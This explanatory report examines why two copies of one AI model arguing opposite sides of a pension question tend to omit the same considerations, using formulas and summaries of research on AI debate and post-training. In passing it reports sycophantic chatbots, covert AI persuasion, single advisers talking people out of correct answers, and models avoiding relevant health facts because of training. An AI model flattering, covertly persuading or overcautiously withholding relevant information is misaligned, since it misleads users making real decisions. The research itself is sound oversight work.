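# Shared blind spots when one AI model argues both sides

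## What two-sided AI debate is for and what a shared blind spot is

Two-sided AI debate presents a question to a person who has to decide it. Two AI models take turns arguing opposite sides, and the person reads the exchange before deciding. An *advocate* is an AI model instructed to argue one assigned side to a user. In a *same-model debate*, both advocates are copies of one model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's responses) and different instructions. In a *mixed-model debate*, the advocates are different models, usually from different *providers*, the companies or institutes that train models.

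People build such systems partly because a single chatbot is poor at presenting opposing views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that present several viewpoints, attributes this to *post-training*, the training that shapes how a model answers people after it has learned to predict text. Post-training for helpfulness and engagement tends to make chatbots agree with users. The agenda cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots validate users almost 50% more than other humans do when judging the same situation. Chatbots are also good at persuading people. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI beat its human opponents, who included elite debaters.

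The worry has limits. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 recruits used a chatbot platform normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a bot secretly instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The subject rarely came up, and the effect was small, but a single openly persuasive conversation worked well. Someone who asks an AI what to do with their savings is starting a conversation of that kind, and the obvious way to balance it is to have an advocate argue the other side.

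### How a debate runs

This report uses an invented example throughout. A married 62-year-old is about to retire, and the pension scheme offers either a lump sum now or a lifetime annuity, which is a fixed monthly payment until death. The user asks, "Should I take my pension as a lump sum or as a lifetime annuity?" The system tells one copy of a model to argue for the lump sum and another copy to argue for the annuity. The first copy argues that a lump sum gives the user control over the money and a chance of investment growth. The second replies that markets fall, that nobody knows how long they will live, and that a payment that cannot run out is valuable. After two more rounds, on inflation, fees and the temptation to spend, the user chooses.

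Two-sided AI debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a training method to help people supervise AI systems whose answers they could not check unaided. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the empirical assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

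"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. At each step the judge learns something that would have changed the decision, and the debate ends when neither side can change the judge's mind.

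Irving and colleagues were explicit that this procedure does not list all the relevant arguments. Nobody in the exchange mentions that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer. The debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and the path is supposed to stand in for the tree because strong players chose it. A little notation shows what that requires. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge of question q accepts Alice's answer x after hearing Bob's reply y. In a two-move debate Alice has a winning answer when

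∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some answer x survives *every* reply y. Bob need not utter every reply, since if his best one fails, so do the rest. But an actual Bob can search only the replies that his model is able and disposed to produce, a smaller set Y′. What the debate then establishes is that x survives every y in Y′. A decisive objection outside Y′ costs Alice nothing, and the transcript looks just the same to the judge.

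The only machine experiment in the 2018 proposal could not have this problem, because both players saw the whole image they were debating. They argued over which handwritten digit it showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a simple image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels and 88.9% when the two players, one honest and one lying, chose the six.

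A debate staged for a user also differs from the original plan in ways that make omissions more harmful. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training, after which the system could state its answer without debating. Over many training games, an agent that missed a good argument would lose to one that found it. The pension advocates are ordinary chatbots with a paragraph of instructions and have had no such practice. The 2018 agents could also choose their own answers, and even agree, whereas an advocate has to defend its assigned side. Finally, a pension decision means weighing several considerations together. The 2018 paper lists this among its reasons to worry, because a debate explores one line of evidence and it is unclear whether focusing on a single point gives the right result when the points do not simply add up.

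### Why one model often fills both seats

The main reason to have one model argue both sides is to match their strength. Irving and colleagues argued that a much stronger agent can lie in ways its opponent cannot refute. They said symmetry is easy to achieve because the same weights can play both sides. They also suggested letting each agent read the other's internal activations, so that the pair would "become one agent competing against itself." That is attractive for training, but it is a problem for a user who hopes to hear two independent views.

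Using one model for both sides is also more convenient, because there is only one contract, one bill, one privacy review and one set of model behaviors to test before launch. And if the annuity wins, the reason can't be that a better model argued for it.

Two copies of the same model may not argue equally well, though. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, so a model that leans toward annuities may make a weaker case for the lump sum. Some developers use different models for the two sides. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *an ai vs ai debate tool to surface strong arguments and test*, presents a small tool that uses GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Grok-3. It randomly assigns two of the models to opposite sides and has the user vote before and after reading. The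 tool reveals which model argued which side only after the second vote.

### What debate did for human judges

Same-model debate seems to help people, at least with questions of fact. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing, and wrote ten narrower questions on each. Each question paired a true statement with a false one. For supersonic aircraft, one true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government funded exploratory research and dropped it as unviable.

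Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. In each round, both copies wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds. In the prompts, the researchers forbade conceding and tied each copy to a broader stance (supersonic aircraft exist, or they do not), because they thought that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward the same position in different words.

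The judges were non-experts from Prolific, an online panel, and were told not to look anything up. Each chose a statement, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate, and chose again. A separate group instead questioned a single adviser, the same Claude model arguing for only one statement, which could be true or false.

| | Two advocates | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
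| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 20.65% | 20.0% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4.35% | 22.5% |
| Mean confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |
| p-value for the change in accuracy | .028 | 1.0 |

In head counts, 38 of the 92 debate readers were right beforehand and 53 afterwards: the debate corrected 19 people and misled 4. The p-value comes from McNemar's test, which compares the numbers of people who switched in each direction, with a Holm correction for the many comparisons in the paper. (The paper's headline sample of 507 people covers five human experiments. The comparison of accuracy before and after a debate rests on these 92.)

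The adviser moved judges from a wrong answer to the right one about as often as the debate did. But it also talked more than a fifth of its audience out of a correct answer, and left people more confident on average. In the debate, the opponent helped mostly by keeping judges from being talked out of correct answers.

An earlier experiment fits that reading. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue both sides of true-or-false claims about COVID-19 before 68 judges, who could question either side. They ran 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of adviser sessions.

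The 2026 result calls for caution, partly because Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against the adviser for human judges. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily happen by chance in samples of this size. The difference in gains is clearer, and Rahman and colleagues did find a significant advantage for debate in a direct comparison. People who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still below chance. When another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, they scored 58.4%, not reliably above chance. No domain expert checked the statements. AI judges did not benefit consistently either. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short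 of significance.

The researchers measured only accuracy and confidence, which is the larger limitation for anyone building a debate about pensions. Each judge chose between two prepared statements, one of which was always true. In a sample debate on supersonic flight, the advocate for the true statement brings up Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and that fact largely settles the question. The researchers did not count the relevant facts that both copies left out, and a judge could pick the right statement after a debate that missed half of what was relevant. The study also did not pair different models, so it cannot show whether a different model would have raised more of the relevant facts.

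### What counts as a shared blind spot

In the pension debate, neither advocate mentions what happens to a surviving spouse. A plain lifetime annuity stops when the retiree dies, but many schemes offer a joint version that pays less each month and continues for the spouse. If the spouse has little income of their own, this may be the most important part of the decision. The lump-sum advocate has a strong incentive to raise it, since the spouse's position is about the best argument against a plain annuity. The user reads three lively rounds, finds the annuity case stronger, and signs up for the annuity.

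A *consideration* is a fact, reason, risk or option that bears on the user's question. A *shared blind spot* is a consideration that matters to the user and that neither advocate raises, or an error that neither corrects. It would also be a shared blind spot if both advocates wrongly assumed that the annuity rises with inflation. If only one advocate overlooks the spouse, the other can raise the point, which is what debate is for. A shared omission leaves no trace in the transcript, and the advocates' disagreement shows only that they differ about what they did mention.

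Detecting a shared blind spot therefore takes something from outside the debate. A *reference list* is a list of considerations gathered independently of the advocates and used to check the debate. *Coverage* is the share of that list that the debate raises, and the *joint miss rate* is the share of considerations or errors that both advocates miss. If a pension counsellor lists ten considerations and the debate raises seven, coverage is 70% and the joint miss rate is 30%. *Error correlation* measures how much more often two sources fail on the same items than independent sources would, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical failures). It matters when the second advocate comes from another provider or from the same *model family*, meaning models from one provider built on related training data and designs. A remedy that needs no second model is a *human-supplied objection*, which a person writes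 and adds to the debate, whether or not a model would have raised it. The spouse could supply the missing objection in this example.

Blind spots look alike in a transcript but have different causes, and a fix for one may do nothing for another. The simplest is a *knowledge gap*, where neither copy has the fact. Suppose the user's scheme changed its rules last month, and members must now choose the joint annuity before the first payment or lose the option permanently. If the model was trained before the change and the system can't access the scheme's documents, neither copy can mention the new rule, however long they debate.

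The omission of the spouse is more likely a *recall gap*. Almost any current chatbot will explain survivor benefits correctly if asked what happens to a widow or widower under a plain annuity. Both copies could have stated the point, but nothing in the question or in the opponent's turns prompted them to. Asking a fresh copy directly is an easy way to tell a recall gap from a knowledge gap.

In a *framing gap*, both advocates accept the question as the user put it. *Framing* is the way a question is posed, which determines what options and reasons seem relevant. "Lump sum or annuity?" offers two options, and the instructions assign one to each advocate. Neither has a reason to point out that some schemes allow a mixture, or that the user could retire a year later. The wording also treats the pension as one person's money, which is another way the spouse gets left out. Proponents of debate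 have acknowledged this kind of weakness. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how an AI company might argue that a research agent trained by debate is honest enough to use. They concede in a footnote that debate might not catch claims that are true but subtly misleading, or "suboptimal framings", in the agent's work. Every sentence in such work can be accurate, leaving an opponent with no false statement to attack.

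The remaining kind is a *policy gap*, where post-training or the provider's rules discourage a model from raising something it could readily state. The user's health is a plausible example. Someone with a serious illness can expect fewer annuity payments, which bears directly on the choice. A model whose training discourages remarks about how long a user may live could leave this out on both sides, perhaps suggesting a financial adviser instead. Asking the model directly is less informative here, because it may refuse or answer vaguely even when it knows the answer. The categories can also overlap. A model might avoid the subject of death because of its training and therefore never consider the spouse.

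## Why two copies of one model leave out the same things

Two copies of one model differ only in a few lines of instructions, so whatever made the first copy miss the surviving spouse is also present in the second. Two human advisers might both forget the spouse, but they would do so for different reasons, since they have had different training, clients and families.

### What the instruction changes

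A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The text so far includes the user's question, the opponent's turns, and the instruction "argue for the annuity". That instruction reliably changes the conclusion the model defends, but which considerations come up, and how early, depends heavily on associations that training stored in the weights.

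A simplified formula separates the two effects. Let w(c) stand for how readily the model produces consideration c after reading the user's question, and f(c, s) for how well c serves side s. Then

chance that the advocate for side s raises c ∝ w(c) · f(c, s).

The two pension advocates share w but have different values of f, so they pick different points. Investment growth, which supports the lump sum, and the risk of living to 95, which supports the annuity, both have a high w. The point about the surviving spouse strongly supports the lump sum, but if its w is a fiftieth of that of investment growth, it will seldom come up in three short turns. In real models, the instruction also shifts w somewhat.

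*LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave some of the same reasons when answering as people with different politics. The researchers gave six open models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. Each model answered as 21 kinds of person (far left, far right, aged 81, from Brazil and so on) under 20 wordings of the instruction, which produced 156,240 answers. Political personas changed the stances a great deal, and one model, Mixtral, moved to either extreme when asked. The researchers then grouped sentences with similar meanings from the roughly 70,000 open-ended answers and kept the groups that gave a reason for a stance. On social questions, 32 of these reasons appeared under every political orientation, and pairs of orientations shared another 79.

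That overlap would be smaller in a debate, because opposed advocates can't take the same position. A far-left and a far-right persona can both favor legal marijuana, so both may call it less harmful than other legal substances. The models were also small by current standards. Still, the experiment shows that a new persona can change a model's stance while the model keeps many of the same reasons to draw on.

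### How training ranks considerations

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. If writers who compare lump sums with annuities usually discuss growth, inflation and longevity, the model learns to follow such a question with those subjects. Survivor benefits may be just as common in the training text but appear mostly on pages about widows, divorce or estate planning. The model then has a recall gap, because it knows about survivor benefits but doesn't mention them when asked "lump sum or annuity?"

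Researchers call a model at this stage a base model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) presents evidence that base models already strongly favor certain outputs. With suitable prompts, they converged on the same outputs that models prefer after further training. In the same study, models trained on a mixture of conventional and deliberately implausible metaphors learned only the patterns that fit what they already tended to write. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that a default found in one model family's base model predicted where a separately trained family would settle, which suggests that the default comes from the task and the data.

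Post-training then usually narrows the range. A common first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. In a later stage, people compare pairs of answers, and training shifts the model toward the kind people prefer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes work by Karouzos and colleagues, who traced several post-training paths and found that much of the loss of variety happens during supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists further studies in which training on human preferences reduced variety, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts.

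Human raters contribute to this through what researchers call typicality bias. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), that raters tend to favor answers to which a base model gives higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Some algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a rater's score for consideration c is its usefulness u(c) plus a bonus for familiarity, α log p₀(c), where p₀(c) is the probability that the model raised c before this training. Preference training commonly maximizes the average score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting model. The best solution to that problem is

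p(c) ∝ p₀(c)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(c)/β).

Because the exponent on p₀ is greater than 1, the gap between common and rare considerations widens. Suppose investment growth starts out ten times as likely to be mentioned as the spouse. If the two are equally useful and α equals β, growth ends up a hundred times as likely. More data doesn't help, because the model has learned the raters' preferences correctly. A rater who valued mentioning the spouse highly enough could reverse the effect through u, but can't reward it when both answers being compared leave the spouse out.

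Narrowing isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and data. Some defaults also come from later training rather than pretraining. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in AI-written stories to preference data. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* cites an estimate that the number of plausible next steps in a text falls from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 after post-training. That drop may overstate the loss of ideas, because a model can lose many ways of phrasing a point and still be able to make it.

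### Which topics gained and lost in post-training

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) provide the most direct evidence on considerations in *Narrowing the Horizon*. They compared eight open model families before and after post-training: Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 3 and Apertus. In each family they tested a base model of about 8 billion parameters, its post-trained version, and a larger post-trained model. They also tested four inexpensive models from leading developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) and ClimateGPT, a model specialized in climate questions.

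Each prompt asked for one sentence on a subject such as the "most promising concrete pathway" to "resolve the climate crisis." Combining four adjectives, four nouns and four goals gave 64 prompts, and each model answered each prompt 50 times, for 92,800 answers in all. Another model, GPT-5 mini, extracted the key terms. The researchers sorted 12,000 of these terms into 48 topics, partly by hand. A program assigned the rest by similarity, with about 88% accuracy in a manual check.

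To estimate how post-training changed how often answers mentioned each topic, Peter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the number of answers, out of 50, that mentioned it. The model adjusts for differences between families and between prompts, and estimates the average shift from base to post-trained in log-odds. If the probability of a mention is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and a log-odds change of b multiplies the odds by e^b.

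Post-training made mentions of renewable energy much more common. Mentions of three other topics became rarer: alternative economic systems (including green finance and basic income), socio-political approaches (such as collective action and systemic change), and nuclear energy. A response from one base version of Gemma 2 called for "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level," while the post-trained version's response recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

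The researchers found similar results when they applied the same method to poverty and homelessness, comparing the eight base models with the large post-trained ones across 51,200 answers and 64 topics. The average distance in meaning between key terms fell from 0.71 to 0.59. The table lists the shifts for which Peter and colleagues give a figure. As an illustration, its last column shows what share of answers would mention a topic after the shift if 10% of base-model answers mentioned it.

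| Question | Topic | Log-odds change | Odds multiplied by | From 10% of answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Renewable energy (large models) | +3.8 | 45 | 83% |
| Climate | Nuclear energy | −2.0 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| Poverty | Universal basic income | +3.3 | 27 | 75% |
| Poverty | Reskilling | +2.4 | 11 | 55% |
| Poverty | Landlordship reform | −3.1 | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Poverty | Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.037 | 0.4% |

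Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but that figure is the increase in the odds. In the illustration, the share of answers mentioning the topic rises about eightfold, which is still a very large change. The suppressed topics matter more for debate. When a topic falls from one answer in ten to one in two hundred, the model has practically stopped raising it by default, whichever side it is arguing.

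When asked about climate, models suppress a topic that includes basic income, but when asked about poverty, they promote basic income more than most other ideas, so the suppression doesn't follow a simple rule against radical ideas. Different models also suppress different things. The four leading models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the earlier post-trained models did, and they promoted carbon pricing more. On most other topics they were more extreme, mentioning a topic either nearly always or hardly ever. Someone setting up a debate therefore can't assume that an omission found in one model generation will persist in the next.

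Two remedies partly helped. When the researchers had the leading models first list 15 ideas and make them bolder and more distinct, the final answers were more varied and mentioned renewable energy a little less uniformly. But mentions of alternative economic systems stayed close to zero, and clean transportation became rarer. The researchers scored only the final sentence, so ideas listed and then dropped didn't count. ClimateGPT, the second remedy, had the most varied key terms of the post-trained models and stayed closest to the base models' pattern, but it also skewed how often alternative economic systems appeared.

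The comparison has weaknesses. Base models don't follow instructions well, so they received an unfinished sentence to complete, and that format may explain some of the difference. At least one model, a post-trained OLMo, misunderstood the word "concrete" and answered that a reinforced concrete structure would withstand the effects of climate change. Also, one sentence about the "best" solution shows only a model's first choice, while an advocate with three turns can bring up others.

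Longer answers cover more arguments but still leave many out. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models neutral questions about 28 contested topics, such as abolishing capital punishment. They checked the answers against 243 key points from an existing collection, written by a professional debater to summarize the main arguments on each side. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the key points on average. Each model also gave 20 shorter answers per topic, five each at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words. Depending on the model, 25.5% to 34.6% of the key points were not asserted in any of these shorter answers, and only 13.4% to 22.2% appeared in at least half the answers at each of the four limits.

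Some of the points counted as missing did appear in the answers, but the researchers didn't count an argument that a model mentioned only to rebut. A model arguing only one side would probably assert more of that side's points. But sampling one model repeatedly isn't equivalent to consulting several people, since twenty answers left out a quarter or more of a fairly standard list.

### A formal account of shared error

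Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a mathematical account of why identical models reinforce one another. In their cooperative debates, several models answer a question, read all the answers, and answer again, for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. Each model can change its answer.

The theory supposes that behind every text there is a latent concept θ, the underlying idea that the text expresses. A model with parameters φ (its weights and other settings) reads the question x and the previous answers z₁, …, zₙ, infers which concepts are likely, and writes from them. The main assumption is that once the concept and the parameters are fixed, the question and the earlier answers have no further influence on what the model writes. From this Estornell and Liu derive

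P(z | x, z₁, …, zₙ, φ) ∝ Σ_θ P(z | θ, φ) · P(x | θ, φ) · P(θ | φ) · ∏ⱼ P(zⱼ | θ, φ),

where z is the model's next answer. The first three factors describe what the model would write alone: how it expresses a concept, how well the concept explains the question, and how common the concept is in its experience. The product at the end is the influence of the debate. Each earlier answer adds weight to the concepts that would have made it likely.

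The pension debate shows how two advocates can disagree and still strengthen a reading of the question that both accepted from the start. Suppose a copy gives a 95% chance that the question is about one person's money and a 5% chance that it is about a household's security. The odds are 19 to 1 for the money reading. In the opening round, one advocate talks about growth and the other about running out of funds. Suppose each speech is four times as likely under the money reading. The odds become 19 × 4 × 4, or 304 to 1, and the household reading falls from 5% to about 0.3%.

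Estornell and Liu prove three related results. With n copies of one model, the probability that a round changes the most likely concept goes to zero as n grows. If many earlier answers point to the same concept, that concept alone comes to determine the next answer. The last result concerns shared misconceptions. A model has a misconception when some wrong concept θ′ seems to explain questions better than the true concept θ* more than half the time:

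P[ P(x | θ′, φ) > P(x | θ*, φ) ] > 1/2, for questions x drawn from θ*.

Average accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more participants share a misconception. Adding models doesn't solve this if they learned the same mistake from their training data.

The experiments support this account, but they also show that copies can still help one another. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when it appeared in more of the 11 responses they read. On three of the four benchmarks, ordinary debate also helped less when the opening answers were more alike. Six copies of GPT-3.5 raised their accuracy from 53% to 88% on arithmetic and from 80% to 84% on yes-or-no questions, while six copies of Mistral went from 66% to 65% on high-school exam questions. The arithmetic gain was probably large because random slips, unlike false beliefs in the weights, differ from one sample to the next, so other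 copies can correct them.

This theory only partly fits two advocates with assigned sides. The first two results are limits for large numbers of participants, but the pension debate has only two. More importantly, the advocates aren't allowed to concede, so they can't converge on an answer. The theory also concerns wrong answers, but a debate can omit the spouse without containing a false sentence. Its main assumption is also strong, since a real advocate can pick out a particular phrase its opponent used and attack it.

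If the assigned side counts as part of x, the two advocates have different values of P(x | θ, φ) but the same P(θ | φ) and P(z | θ, φ). A reading of the question that is rare for one copy therefore starts out equally rare for the other. The copies also share errors. If the weights encode the false claim that the annuity rises with inflation, the annuity advocate will use it, and the lump-sum advocate, who would gain most by correcting it, will have no reason to doubt it.

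When the copies aren't required to hold a side, their conclusions can drift too. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), GPT-3.5 played a Republican, a Democrat and an agent with no assigned politics, and each rated its view from 0 to 10 as the discussion went on. When the unassigned agent leaned clearly to one side, the partisan on the other side moved toward that side. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the Republican agent similarly drifted toward a neutral position, while the Democrat stayed fairly steady. Forbidding concessions, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 study with human judges, prevents this visible convergence but doesn't widen the set of reasons both copies draw on.

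### Assigned dissent in people and models

People who argue an assigned side have limits too. Research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) found that people who play devil's advocate can struggle to argue points they don't believe, and may offer weaker or superficial objections. The best-known experiments on devil's advocacy, by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, are about its effect on listeners.

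In an early study, people in groups of four considered compensation for an injury, communicating only by computer. Nearly everything they read from the others was scripted. According to Nemeth's own account, *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), participants who faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who received the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original view.

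Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a more credible devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same comments in every condition. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate, and the others knew that the experimenter had assigned the advocate's role. The advocate's real opinion was unknown, known to oppose the assigned position, or known to match it. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who had faced any of the three advocates, including the one known to believe the argument. Results didn't differ among the three devil's-advocate conditions.

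Because the arguments were identical, these experiments can't show what a role-player leaves out. They are relevant to the person reading the pension debate, who may think less independently because they know both advocates are following instructions. That would make a shared blind spot more harmful, since only the reader might still think of the spouse. This assumes that readers react to assigned AI advocates as Nemeth's participants did to assigned people, which is a guess. Those participants faced a lone dissenter from a view they already held, whereas many users of a two-sided debate will not have made up their minds.

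Models may also argue unequally well for and against their own views, but the evidence is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, repeatedly and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated one another over three turns each, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four won more often when they defended the view they had expressed beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which model had written them or what that model believed, it rated those *against* the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

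The first result may reflect the judge more than the debaters. In debates where both sides wrote at once, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever model argued it. If its leanings resembled the debaters', they would have won more often with their own views because the judge already agreed. Model judges have other habits that make them poor substitutes for a user, including a preference for predictable text, which *Is the Judge Its Twin?* documents. The study had no human judges, and Carro and colleagues didn't count how many distinct considerations each side raised. That count matters because a clear, relevant case for the lump sum could still omit the spouse.

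A model's leaning might also affect which points it develops seriously. In the answers that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan collected, all eight models gave more space to socially libertarian arguments than to authoritarian ones. When an answer opened with an authoritarian argument, the model went on to dismiss it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for libertarian openings. The models were answering neutral questions. An instruction to argue one side would remove much of the dismissal, but the model might still have fewer arguments readily available for the disfavored side.

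### Whether opposed incentives fill the gaps

Defenders of debate reply that two advocates should search harder than a single adviser would, because each gains from raising the points the other would like to hide. If the annuity advocate says nothing about inflation, the lump-sum advocate has a strong reason to mention it. This works for many considerations, and it is a good reason to prefer two advocates to one.

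However, it works only for points that favor a side. Each advocate loses if the user chooses a mixture of lump sum and annuity, or decides to pay for independent advice before signing. Better debating doesn't help with such options, because both sides do better by not mentioning them. The agents that Irving and colleagues proposed were free to choose their answers, so they could have argued for the mixture.

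The model must also be able to bring the point to mind. In the formula at the start of this section, incentives act through f, the value of a point to a side. The point about the spouse already has a very high f for the lump-sum advocate. The model omits it because w is low, and an incentive to win doesn't supply an association that the question fails to trigger. If the scheme changed its rules after the model was trained, w is zero for points that depend on the new rules, and no incentive can help.

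For recall gaps, considering more arguments can partly make up for a low w. If each candidate argument the advocate considers before writing has a 2% chance of being the point about the spouse, ten independent candidates give an 18% chance of finding it, and fifty give a 64% chance. Real candidates are less independent, because a model that has just listed growth, fees and inflation tends to continue with similar points. An opponent's turn can also help by supplying a new cue. For example, the phrase "a payment that cannot run out" might lead the other copy to ask whose lifetime the payment covers.

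Training for debate, as Irving and colleagues intended, would strengthen the incentive, but training can reward a consideration only if the model raises it during training. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a consideration in a game, there is an 82% chance that neither copy raises it in 1,000 games. It would probably come up in a much longer training run, but the pension advocates have had no such training, and nothing happens to them if they lose.

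## How to calculate and measure what both advocates miss

How much a debate leaves out depends on how many considerations each advocate misses and how often both miss the same ones. Suppose a reference list contains everything that matters to the user. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the list that the two advocates miss, and let r be their error correlation. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

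The first term is the overlap expected by chance. If each advocate independently misses 30% of the list, both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. The second term is the overlap beyond chance. Here r is the ordinary correlation between two columns, one per advocate, with a 1 for each consideration that advocate misses and a 0 for each one it doesn't. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged, so it doesn't depend on how language models work.

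| Error correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 30% | Both miss, if each misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.26 | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.36 | 16.6% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

When r is 1, the advocates miss exactly the same considerations, so the second one adds nothing to coverage. (If their miss rates differ, r can't get that high, because the two can't jointly miss more than the better advocate misses alone. With miss rates of 20% and 40%, the maximum is 0.61.)

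Lowering the advocates' miss rates can reduce the joint miss rate more than lowering the correlation between their misses. If each advocate misses 30% of the list and the correlation is 0.36, the joint miss rate is 16.6%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 cuts that by about two percentage points. Lowering both miss rates to 20% instead cuts it by almost seven, to 9.8%, which is nearly as good as removing the correlation altogether. Replacing one advocate with a less correlated model can even raise the joint miss rate. If the new model lowers the correlation to 0.2 but misses 45% of the list, the joint miss rate rises to 18.1%.

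### Where the correlation comes from

Two copies of a model can write independently and still have highly correlated misses, because the model misses some considerations more often than others. Suppose the reference list for the pension question has 20 considerations. Fourteen are familiar, such as growth and inflation, and a copy misses each of these 5% of the time. It misses each of the other six, including the surviving spouse, 90% of the time. For now, this example ignores which side each consideration favors.

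On average, one copy misses 14 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.9 = 6.1 considerations, and both copies miss 14 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.9² = 4.9. If we knew only that each copy misses 30.5% of the list, and assumed that the copies' misses were independent, we would expect both to miss 20 × 0.305² = 1.9. So the second copy catches about one consideration that the first missed, while an independent advocate would catch about four.

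The copies don't influence each other in this calculation. The whole excess comes from uneven difficulty. If pᵢ is the chance that a copy misses consideration i, and p̄ is the average of those chances, then

joint miss rate = average of pᵢ² = p̄² + Var(pᵢ), and therefore r = Var(pᵢ) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

Here r comes to 0.72, an invented but plausible figure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated samples from one model, compared with 0.42 among six models of similar accuracy.

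A third copy would only reduce the number of jointly missed considerations from 4.9 to 4.4. For two different models, the covariance between their miss chances replaces the variance, so the number of joint misses depends on whether they tend to miss the same considerations. If the second model had six blind spots, none shared with the first, the pair would jointly miss only 0.6 considerations. Real pairs do worse than that, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher error correlation between models from the same developer.

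### Three or more models

The formula is exact for two advocates, but no formula that uses only individual miss rates and pairwise correlations can give the joint miss rate of three. For example, models A, B and C could be checked against a list of four considerations. In one case, A and B miss the first consideration, A and C miss the second, B and C miss the third, and no model misses the fourth. In another case, all three miss the first, and each misses a different one of the remaining three. In both cases, each model misses two considerations, each pair jointly misses one, and the pairwise correlations are all zero. But all three models miss the same consideration only in the second case, so their joint miss rate is zero in the first case and one quarter in the second.

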